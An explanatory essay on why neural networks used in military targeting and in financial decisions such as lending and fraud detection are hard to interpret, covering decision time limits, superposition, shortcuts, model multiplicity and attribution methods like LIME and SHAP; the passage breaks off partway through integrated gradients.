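# Limits of interpretability for neural networks in military and financial decisions

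## Where neural networks take part in military and financial decisions, and how much time they leave

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn one set of numbers into another. Armed forces use neural networks to find possible targets in drone video and satellite images. Card companies and banks use them to flag suspicious payments, and some lenders use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay. In each case someone may want to know why the program gave its answer, such as a commander before a strike or an applicant after a refusal. Interpretability is how far a person can understand the inner workings of a model, and for neural networks it is low. Even when an analyst can make sense of an output, an explanation that takes an afternoon comes too late for a crew that has half a minute, or for a trading program that acts within millionths of a second.

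### From numbers to a decision

A network starts from inputs, numbers that describe a case: an applicant's income and debts, say, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Small computing units, arranged in layers, work on these numbers in turn. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, puts the sum through a fixed function $f$ and passes the result to the next layer:

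$$\text{output} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The last layer outputs a score. A toy network might have a single unit and two inputs, an applicant's debts as a share of income (0.6) and the number of payments she missed last year (2). With weights of 1.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −2, the sum is 0.5. A common function, $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, turns that into a risk score of about 0.62. A bank that refuses everyone above a threshold of 0.5 would turn her down, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would give her the loan.

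Real networks have anywhere from thousands to many billions of weights, which a training procedure adjusts bit by bit until the scores fit the known outcomes of past cases. People, however, choose the threshold. They must decide how many good customers to refuse in order to avoid lending to bad ones or, in targeting, how many enemies to miss in order to avoid wrongly marking civilians. The reason an applicant was refused therefore lies partly outside the network, in the choice of threshold.

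Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are also neural networks. They score possible next fragments of text, and the program writes its answer by choosing one fragment after another.

The effect of a score depends on the role people give the software. A decision-support system only recommends, as when it lists possible targets and an officer decides. Other software acts unless a person objects in time, or acts alone, as when a bank's software declines a card at the till. Military writers speak of a human "in" the loop or "on" the loop, but Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that neither phrase guarantees any particular quality of human involvement. A system meant only to recommend can become one that acts unless someone objects, without any change to its code, if an officer receives more recommendations than she can check and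 approves them by default.

### Military uses

The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming more than analysts could watch. By 2019 they had filmed over 4 million hours of footage. The system now draws on more than 150 data sources, including radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled images find and classify objects. On the screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool proposes a weapon for each target.

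Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). During the war with Iran, between those dates, it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) credits Maven with letting 20 people in an American army corps do the targeting work that took 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. NATO's European command has had its own version fully operational since June 2026, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their national forces (TVN24, *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*).

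During that war, the platform included a language model. Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Claude and similar tools had sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. According to BBC sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, analysts reviewed satellite and drone images in Maven, and the data then passed to Claude and other language models, which helped identify targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources and do not establish how much the model's suggestions influenced any one strike, including the one that hit a school in Minab.

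In October 2026 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a long dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted to keep on military use (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Such changes complicate efforts to explain Maven's output, because findings about the internals of one model may not hold for its successor. Outsiders can examine the published weights of an open-weight model, but most can study a closed model only through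 its answers.

Maven's language models are neural networks, and its computer vision almost certainly uses them too, since they have dominated image recognition for more than a decade. The method behind the tool that matches weapons to targets does not appear to be public.

Officially, Maven only makes recommendations. Palantir maintains that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Senate that AI makes no lethal decisions. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Lyngaas points out, leaves open what counts as appropriate.

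Israel's Gospel and Lavender are less well documented. Most of what the public knows comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine in 2023 and 2024. They said that Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, based on features they share with known members. They also said that an approval could take as little as 20 seconds. The Israeli army disputes this description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A score learned from known members implies some kind of machine learning, but not necessarily a neural network, and outsiders cannot say with confidence whether either system contains one. An older programme, the US National Security Agency's Skynet, scored people in Pakistan from their phone records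 to find suspected couriers.

Software has long acted with the least human help in air defence. Since the 1980s, the ground-based Patriot and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator switches that mode on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe their software as expert systems, which apply rules written by engineers. A rule-based program gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can trace which rule it applied. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, automated air defences work only in a narrow range of conditions and within limits that a person sets in advance. Speed and opacity are separate problems, because the military systems that leave people the least time were built from readable rules, while the networks that are hard to interpret are used in systems where, on paper, a person still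 decides.

Outsiders cannot classify much of the software that falls between these cases. Ukrainian gunners use Kropyva, which sends target coordinates to the nearest artillery battery, and GIS Arta, which shares enemy locations in real time. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish whether such programs contain AI or plain automation. Another Ukrainian system, Griselda, is described as AI-based. It gathers intelligence from satellites, drones and social networks, and the minister responsible said that information reaches its user 28 seconds after entering the system.

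### Financial uses

A lender's model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default, and the lender compares that estimate with a threshold. Neural networks are probably the exception among these models. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025), a preprint that combines a literature survey with twenty interviews, describes linear scorecards, decision trees and lists of rules as still common in regulated credit because auditors can check them easily. Some online lenders also use weaker signals, such as the applicant's type of device or email provider. Adding such signals tends to improve the prediction but makes a refusal harder to explain.

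Fraud detection software must judge each payment while the customer waits. Institutions typically use deep networks (networks with many layers) or ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models. Money-laundering checks use similar methods, often with a map of who pays whom. These checks usually alert a human investigator, whereas a fraud system may decline a payment by itself. In trading, networks forecast prices and adjust strategies, and language models scan news and company filings for signs of how a share's price will move. Trading programs commonly place orders on their own, within limits the firm sets in advance.

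These descriptions cover whole sectors. Individual firms disclose much less, often only that they use "machine learning", a term that covers far more than neural networks. For example, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold against bad loans. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, mentions the case but not the type of model. It also reports that most AI in finance is still used for internal productivity and that firms are cautious about critical uses, especially those involving customers.

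### How long there is to intervene

A decision's time limit is the time between a model's output and the last moment when someone or something can still change the action. Published figures rarely measure exactly this, so the table below gives the closest available ones.

For trading, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange message records to time races in which several firms try to trade on the same outdated price. For card payments, Mastercard said in 2024 that its Decision Intelligence Pro software scores a transaction in under 50 milliseconds. The air-defence figure assumes a missile flying at three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometre a second, so a radar that first detects it 30 kilometres away leaves about 30 seconds for the entire response. The last two rows come from American rules on suspicious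 activity reports and from Regulation B, which governs notices to loan applicants.

| Decision | Time available | Who or what can still intervene | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for a price on an exchange | 5–10 microseconds (most common length) | Automatic limits only | Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill |
| Card payment | Under 50 milliseconds for the score | Automatic rules; the customer afterwards | Mastercard |
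| Air defence against a fast missile | About 30 seconds | The crew, if it is already watching | Arithmetic |
| Strike, at 1,000 a day | About 86 seconds on average | Commander and staff | War on the Rocks |
| Strike, at the Iran war's average pace | About 4 minutes on average | Commander and staff | Arithmetic from figures in Harper |
| Planned air sorties | 72 hours | Planners, lawyers, commanders | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
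| Report of suspected money laundering | Usually 30 days from detection | Investigators at the bank | US reporting rules |
| Notice of a loan refusal | 30 days from a completed application | Loan officer, reviewer | Regulation B |

The two averages for strikes need careful interpretation. The 86-second figure comes from dividing a day by a thousand strikes, as if a single officer made every decision in sequence. Ten teams working in parallel would have over fourteen minutes for each strike, and a strike on a building may also follow days of preparation. Other figures suggest less time. Maven can reportedly produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which is 24 times the pace of a thousand strikes a day. Sankar claims that one person can now plan a thousand strikes in four hours, a task that once took 50 people two weeks. That is about 14 seconds of human attention per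 strike. He speaks for the vendor, and planning is a different step from approval, but his claim suggests what the platform's builder counts as success.

The source of a time limit also matters. Physics sets the limit in air defence, but the pace of strikes on fixed targets is largely a choice, since a warehouse will usually still be there in an hour. Commanders who defend this pace argue that some targets move and that whoever decides faster has the advantage, which is true of a missile launcher on a truck but much less so of a headquarters. Card payments are fast because customers will not wait, but a customer whose card is wrongly declined can call the bank and try again, while nobody can undo a strike. Even when the deadline is long, the decision itself may be fast. A lender's software may score an application in a second, and the remaining weeks help only if a person uses them to review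 the file.

An explanation must also arrive within these limits to affect a decision. Some explanation methods need heavy computation, which Evite and colleagues note can conflict with the speed that trading and fraud detection require. Their interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions for any system, and speed and cost as practical constraints.

### Who wants an explanation, and of what

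An intelligence analyst or a fraud clerk has to decide immediately whether to rely on a single output. A short hint about what the system may have misread would help them more than a full explanation that arrives too late. A military commander or a bank's risk officer is responsible for thousands of outputs, and has more use for knowing under what conditions the system fails and where to set its threshold. Many banking guidelines also expect boards of directors to understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them.

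An applicant who is denied a loan wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she could do differently next time, and in many countries the law entitles her to some explanation. People hit by a military strike get no notice and no chance to appeal. Survivors and relatives may get an explanation, but only from an inquiry.

Validators are specialists, independent of the developers, who test a model before and during its use. They need the most technical detail because they must judge whether the method is sound for its purpose, not just whether one answer looks sensible. Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. The commentary in War on the Rocks cites the American review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. It argues that such lessons would be impossible to learn if nobody could follow how a system reached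 a target. This is slightly overstated, since logs of inputs and outputs record part of what happened even when the model is opaque, though not why the model produced those outputs.

Official bodies have such different readers in mind that they define the key terms differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several of these definitions. American regulators define explainability as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", which is what a validator wants to know. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it as easy-to-understand information that lets affected people grasp how an outcome came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is close to what much of the research literature calls interpretability. A bank could meet the OECD's definition with a clear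 letter to each customer and still have nothing to show a validator.

Under the more useful convention, interpretability concerns a model's inner workings, while explainability is how far someone can give reasons for its output, whether or not anyone understands those workings. The difference matters because a reason can sound right and have little to do with what the network computed.

An audit is an independent examination of a system and its records against a stated standard. It may draw on explanations but does not depend on them. For example, an auditor can give a lender's model ten thousand invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and count the refusals for each sex without examining the model's weights.

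## Why a network's reasoning cannot be read from its parameters

If the lender did give that auditor the model's parameters (its weights and constants), she could reproduce every decision exactly but would probably still not learn why the model refused a particular applicant. Part of the difficulty appears even in a network with two inputs, and the rest comes from the size of networks and the way they learn.

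### A network small enough to check by hand

A card company wants an alarm for suspicious payments. Its program receives two signals: $x_1$ is 1 if the payment comes from abroad and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 if the customer's phone is abroad and 0 otherwise. Either signal alone is a warning, because the card and the phone are then in different countries. Both together suggest only that the customer is travelling. A network with two hidden units, meaning units between the inputs and the output, can sound the alarm in the right cases:

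$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

The function max(0, …) leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. An output of 1 means an alarm.

| Payment abroad ($x_1$) | Phone abroad ($x_2$) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A payment from abroad raises the output from 0 to 1 if the phone is at home and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the phone is abroad. An auditor therefore cannot tell from any single weight whether foreign payments count against a customer. The weight on $x_1$ is +1 in both hidden units, but the effect of $x_1$ on the output depends on whether $h_2$ rises above zero, which depends on $x_2$.

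Nor are these the only weights that do the job. An engineer could multiply everything that enters the second unit by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten:

$$h_2=\max(0,\;10x_1+10x_2-10)\qquad y=h_1-0.2h_2$$

In the last row, $h_2$ is now 10 instead of 1, but 0.2 × 10 is still 2, and the output stays the same for every possible input. The auditor therefore cannot tell how much a unit matters from the size of a weight alone. She can still understand this network by running all four cases and noticing the pattern "exactly one of the two", but she supplies that description herself, based on what the network does.

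### What changes in a large network

Testing a network on every possible case soon becomes impractical. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, and a loan application also contains amounts and dates. Any group of inputs may interact, so studying them one at a time can mislead. Reading the weights would also take too long, since a person reading one per second without stopping would need about 32 years to read a billion.

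*Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), a Lieber Institute commentary by the West Point professor Scott Sullivan, calls it functionally impossible to trace a prediction back through millions of operations. A computer can log every operation, but a commander who asked why the system had marked a building would receive a list of multiplications, which would not give her a reason she could evaluate.

Some units in a network come close to representing a single concept, but many respond to several unrelated things. This makes the network's reasoning harder to read than if each unit stood for one concept, such as "tracked vehicle" or "recent missed payment". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes how a single unit may respond to city names, date formats, fragments of programming code and proper names, depending on the context. The leading explanation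 is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a combination of units.

For example, two units can carry three concepts if the network represents city names as the pair (1, 0), dates as (−0.5, 0.87) and code as (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by that concept's pair, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. If a text contains only a city name, the units hold (1, 0), and the test gives 1 for cities and 0 for dates and code. If it contains a city name and a date, the pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for both concepts give only about 0.5. If all three are present, the pairs cancel and the network detects nothing. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. An analyst who watched only the first unit would see it react to all three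 concepts.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and collaborators trained small networks to study this effect. The rarer each concept was in the data, the more the networks relied on shared units. Large networks show similar signs. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the share of units with several meanings rises in the later layers. Such units are also very common in the first layers of language models. Elhage and collaborators expect superposition itself to occur in real networks, but they are much less sure that the geometric patterns they found in the small ones will.

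Rare concepts are the most likely to share units, which could matter a good deal in targeting. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025), summarizing earlier research, reports that networks tend to give important features their own units and compress less important ones together. Importance here means how much a feature helps improve the score used in training. A hospital marking that appears on only a few roofs in the training images adds little to that score, so a network might well compress it, however important it is to the people inside. Researchers have developed tools for separating concepts that share units, but the parameters themselves are not labeled with the concepts they represent.

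Even a unit with one clear meaning may respond to the wrong feature. Training strengthens any pattern that improves the score, including accidental ones, and researchers call the resulting unintended rule a shortcut. *Be Persistent* (2024) gives the example of a network that detects grass instead of cows. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects cases from practice. Models for diagnosing pneumonia relied on marks that identified the hospital, and image classifiers relied on a photographer's tag. In sheet-metal manufacturing, models predicted product quality from production speed, although quality depended on the forces applied to the metal.

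A network that relies on a shortcut passes ordinary tests as long as the test data contain the same accidental pattern. Shortcuts are easier to catch in some kinds of data than in others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges that its examples lean towards computer vision, partly because shortcuts are easy to visualise there. A table of loan applications offers no picture to inspect. If one branch made many bad loans and also tended to leave a certain field blank, a lender's network could learn to score applicants lower when that field was blank, and the weight on the field would look like any other. *Be Persistent* reports that networks with shortcuts differ statistically from sound ones in the structure of their internal connections. Such a difference might warn a validator that something is wrong, but she would still have to find out what, and the paper tried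 the method on only two kinds of problem.

### Equally accurate networks that disagree

The card company could run its alarm on quite a different network:

$$g_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)\qquad g_2=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1)\qquad y=g_1+g_2$$

This network also gives the right answer in all four cases. It measures how far the two signals differ, whereas the original adds them and checks whether the total is one. If the location data are uncertain and the company enters 0.5 for both signals, the original network outputs 1 and raises the alarm, while the new one outputs 0 and lets the payment through. The four known cases don't show which output is right.

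Developers ordinarily start training a network from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different finished networks, often with the same accuracy. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that it persists even when developers have fixed every design choice.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how often networks that differ only in their random start disagree. They trained 500 such networks on each of two public sets of credit data, one German and one Taiwanese. For each set, they drew 24 networks at random, compared their predictions on every test case, and averaged the results over ten such draws. The networks trained on the Taiwanese data were almost identical in accuracy, at 82.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Yet on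 8.2% of the test cases, at least two of the 24 networks disagreed. On the German data, this happened in 57% of cases.

Both figures count a case if even one of the 24 networks disagrees with the rest, so they overstate how often any two networks conflict. The Taiwanese figure implies that two networks picked at random disagree on between 0.7% and 4.3% of cases. The German set is unusually small, with 800 records, and Black and colleagues treat it as an outlier, so the Taiwanese result is probably the better guide to a large bank. It still means that the decision in about one case in twelve could depend on a random number. Leaving a single record out of the training data also led to disagreement on 3.1% of the Taiwanese cases and 26% of the German ones.

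Networks that reach the same decision may also base it on different inputs. On the German data, the networks shared on average fewer than two of their five most influential inputs. Black and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier with two possible answers, it is possible to construct another that gives the same answer to every input but whose underlying score responds to small input changes in almost any chosen way. The proof concerns specially constructed models, and trained models may not differ this much, but it shows that two models that make the same decisions don't necessarily make them for the same reasons.

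A bank can record the random start and so reproduce its model exactly, which is useful in an inquiry but does not justify choosing that start over another. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness by training groups of 100 networks in which only one source varied. Varying the starting weights often produced more disagreement on individual cases than varying the order of the training data, even though it produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy. Counting the good models therefore does not measure how much they conflict. The experiments used speech, waveform and image data, so the effects may differ in size in credit.

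Developers can at least report the disagreement, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), which studied predictions of reoffending, proposed that they do so the way they report test error. Black and colleagues had a group of networks vote, with the program abstaining unless the majority was statistically clear, which for ten networks means at least nine must agree. Different groups of ten then never gave contradictory answers on any test case, but they abstained on 3.9% of the Taiwanese cases and 29% of the German ones. A lender could pass those cases to a loan officer, but an air-defence crew with half a minute left would gain much less from a program that abstains.

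Multiplicity also weakens a lender's familiar defence that accuracy forced it to use a network that refuses more applicants from a minority, since other networks may be equally accurate and refuse fewer. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) makes this point about disparate impact, the American legal doctrine on practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more than another. By then several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives while developing their models. Some variety between lenders' networks may also help applicants, since a person wrongly refused by one lender may be accepted by another. For this reason *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes deliberate, controlled randomness from unnoticed randomness.

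### Which obstacles disclosure can remove

People complain that models are "black boxes" for several reasons, and publishing the model addresses only some of them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out three reasons identified by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between human reasoning and mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions. Complexity is a further obstacle, because a program can be too long for anyone to read even when every line makes sense.

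Disclosure ends secrecy, but it is harder to decide who should receive the information. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, describe defence firms that keep their methods proprietary because they fear losing a competitive advantage. They suggest keeping systems closed to the market but opening them to trusted government partners under contract. Bank supervisors have a similar problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that what supervisors can see of a model depends partly on whether the bank built it or bought it. Full publication can do harm, because an enemy who knew what a targeting model looks for could disguise his trucks. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that people may exploit what they learn about a system, but argue that organisations also use this risk as an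 excuse to hide bias and poor work. They conclude that organisations should not decide alone what to keep secret.

Someone who cannot read code gains little from receiving it, but she can hire an expert, as courts do, or her employer can train her. People can also understand a complex program if they have its code and enough time, as with the rule-based air-defence programs. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), similarly says that a complex decision tree would still be transparent.

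A network is opaque in the narrow sense if an expert with every parameter and plenty of time still cannot find the reasons for its outputs. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes this opacity to training, rather than a programmer, determining part of the program. The Lieber Institute commentary quotes a scholar who considers such models unintelligible no matter how much mathematics anyone knows. That claim is probably too strong, because the two-signal network is fully intelligible and no one has shown at what size a network stops being so. Still, publishing the parameters of the networks that armies and banks use today would leave them mostly opaque.

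Other disclosures would still be useful. Cofone and Strandburg list the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the error rates for different groups, none of which requires interpreting the weights. They would presume that an organisation must disclose more if the errors fall much more heavily on one group, unless the organisation shows otherwise. For a targeting system, the corresponding figure would be how often it marks civilians as fighters. This is hard to obtain because an army may never find out whom it hit, whereas a lender eventually learns which of its loans went bad.

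### The comparison with human judgment

Nobody can read a loan officer's reasons from her brain cells either. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics may hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, reported by Young (2022), support this view by showing that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones.

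The psychological evidence behind this objection goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On this view, people explaining a choice mostly infer a plausible cause, as an observer would. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, applies the idea to war and describes several of the experiments. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent, yet none mentioned the word pair as a reason. In another study, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly left them with the one they had rejected. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and those who did not notice readily gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had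 been left with.

Despite these results, Kovite acknowledges that people correctly identify an influence when it was noticeable and they find it plausible that it affected them. A missing radar signal meets both conditions, unlike a memorised word pair, which meets neither. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) presents the wider debate as polarised, with Nisbett and Wilson on one side and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon on the other. People are especially prone to forgetting and invention when they give accounts afterwards, so an officer's notes from the moment of decision deserve more trust than her later testimony.

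Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, splits the argument into two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders and that, if so, the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken. Even if the first premise is true, it does not show that the demand is mistaken, because an account of one's reasons does more than report a cause. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. He later explained that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, that the detection system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He also mentioned a gut feeling, which Kovite suspects decided the matter. She may be right, but his superiors could still check each stated reason against the facts and judge whether the reasons justified his decision.

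The law of war often requires knowing what a decision-maker took to be a good reason. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, a commander must make an honest and reasonable judgment on the information available at the time. Investigators can test her account by asking what she would have done if the radar had detected nothing, and her answers can contradict one another or the record. Investigators can also put such questions to a network, and in one respect they will get better evidence, because they can rerun the same case a thousand times with one input changed, while a person remembers the previous question. But the result is a record of outputs, which does not state what the network took to be a good reason. A language model will produce such a statement on request, but that statement is another output that needs checking.

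Whether a network can be held responsible is a separate question from whether its reasoning can be understood. A court or an employer can punish a person, and she can accept blame, apologise or resolve to act differently. Engineers can retrain a network, but it has no duties to neglect. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that an AI which truly explained its reasoning would need far more moral autonomy than anyone now attributes to such systems. Blame for a network's error therefore falls on the people who built, approved or relied on it. An inquiry can ask the officer who approved a strike what tests of the system she had seen and what she checked herself. If she had 20 seconds to decide, she may only be able to answer that the system recommended the strike.

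## Scoring the inputs behind a single decision

A loan officer who reviews a refusal usually wants to know which facts about the applicant raised the risk score, and by how much. Feature attribution gives each input a score that estimates how much it contributed to one output. A separate program usually calculates these scores after the model produces its output, which makes them a post-hoc explanation. Nothing guarantees that such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the output. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods.

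### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME needs only a model's answers, so it works with any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to approximate a complicated model in the neighbourhood of a single case. If an image network has labelled a vehicle as a tank, LIME divides the image into patches, greys out a random selection of them and runs the network on the altered image. After many repetitions, it fits a simple formula $g$, a weighted sum of the visible patches, to the network's outputs $f$. The program looks for the formula that minimises

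$$\sum_{z}e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $z$ is an altered one and $D$ is the distance between them. The first factor gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. Capping the number of patches keeps the formula short enough to read, and the formula's coefficients are the scores.

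The choice of $\sigma$ can change the explanation completely. The card company's alarm sounds if either the payment or the phone is abroad but not both, so the output is 0 for a traveller for whom both are abroad. If all four cases count equally, the best-fitting formula gives both signals a score of zero, as if neither mattered. If a case's weight falls tenfold for each signal that differs from hers, both signals score −0.82. The second answer is more useful, because removing either signal would set off the alarm. But an analyst who didn't already understand the network would have no obvious way to tell which setting to trust.

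LIME also draws its variants at random, so two runs can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it fairly robust to this noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME explanations carry uncertainties that users should not overlook. LIME cannot explain some behaviour at all. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of patches can express that. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even for inputs close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it well, though Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the program can measure the misfit and report it to the user.

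### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP borrows its method from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payment. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

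where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when $i$ becomes known too. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average change that the input brings, over every order in which someone could reveal the inputs.

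Suppose a lender's network predicts an applicant's default risk from only her debt and her late payments. When neither is known, it predicts 0.20, the average for all applicants. It predicts 0.30 when only the debt is known, 0.25 when only the late payments are known, and 0.60 when both are known.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Change due to debt | Change due to late payments |
|---|---|---|
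| Debt first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Late payments first | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Average (the Shapley score) | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The two scores add up to 0.40, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.60. However, debt alone adds only 0.10 and late payments alone only 0.05. The remaining 0.25 is an interaction that appears only when the applicant has both problems. The method splits it equally between the two scores, so neither score shows that the interaction exists.

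A second lender's network might have no interaction between the two inputs. It predicts 0.425 from the debt alone and 0.375 from the late payments alone, and its scores are also 0.225 and 0.175. Suppose the debt figure turns out to belong to another customer, and both lenders treat it as unknown. The first network's prediction drops to 0.25 and the second's to 0.375. If both lenders refuse anyone whose prediction is above 0.30, the first would now lend to her and the second would not, although their explanations were identical.

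The argument for Shapley scores is Lundberg and Lee's proof that no other way of adding up scores for the inputs meets three reasonable conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input's score must not fall if a change to the model makes that input contribute at least as much in every combination of inputs. The proof doesn't show that these conditions match what a loan officer needs to know, and the example of the two lenders suggests that they may not.

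A real network also cannot run with an input missing, so the program has to fill the gap with values from other cases. Ideally, those cases are people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already known. A common shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee describe as an optional assumption, is to treat the inputs as independent and draw the missing values from anyone. The program may then run the network on a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The training data contained no such person, so the output may not be sensible, but it is still included in the average like any other.

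Filling the gaps more realistically creates a different problem, because inputs the network never uses can receive credit. Suppose a network uses only debt, but postcode and debt perfectly predict each other in the data. Knowing the postcode then changes the expected prediction as much as knowing the debt, so each input receives half the credit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier papers that found this version of SHAP can give large scores to completely irrelevant inputs. Exact calculation also requires a prediction for every group of inputs, and twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so most programs estimate the scores.

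### Following the slope

Someone with access to a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. The gradient is accurate about these small changes, but it can miss an input that caused the output. For example, a fraud score might rise from 0 to 1 with the first wrong PIN and stay at 1 after that. For a customer with three wrong PINs, the gradient is zero because a slightly different count would not change the score, even though the wrong PINs are the only reason for the alarm.

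Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slopes on a straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference input, to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

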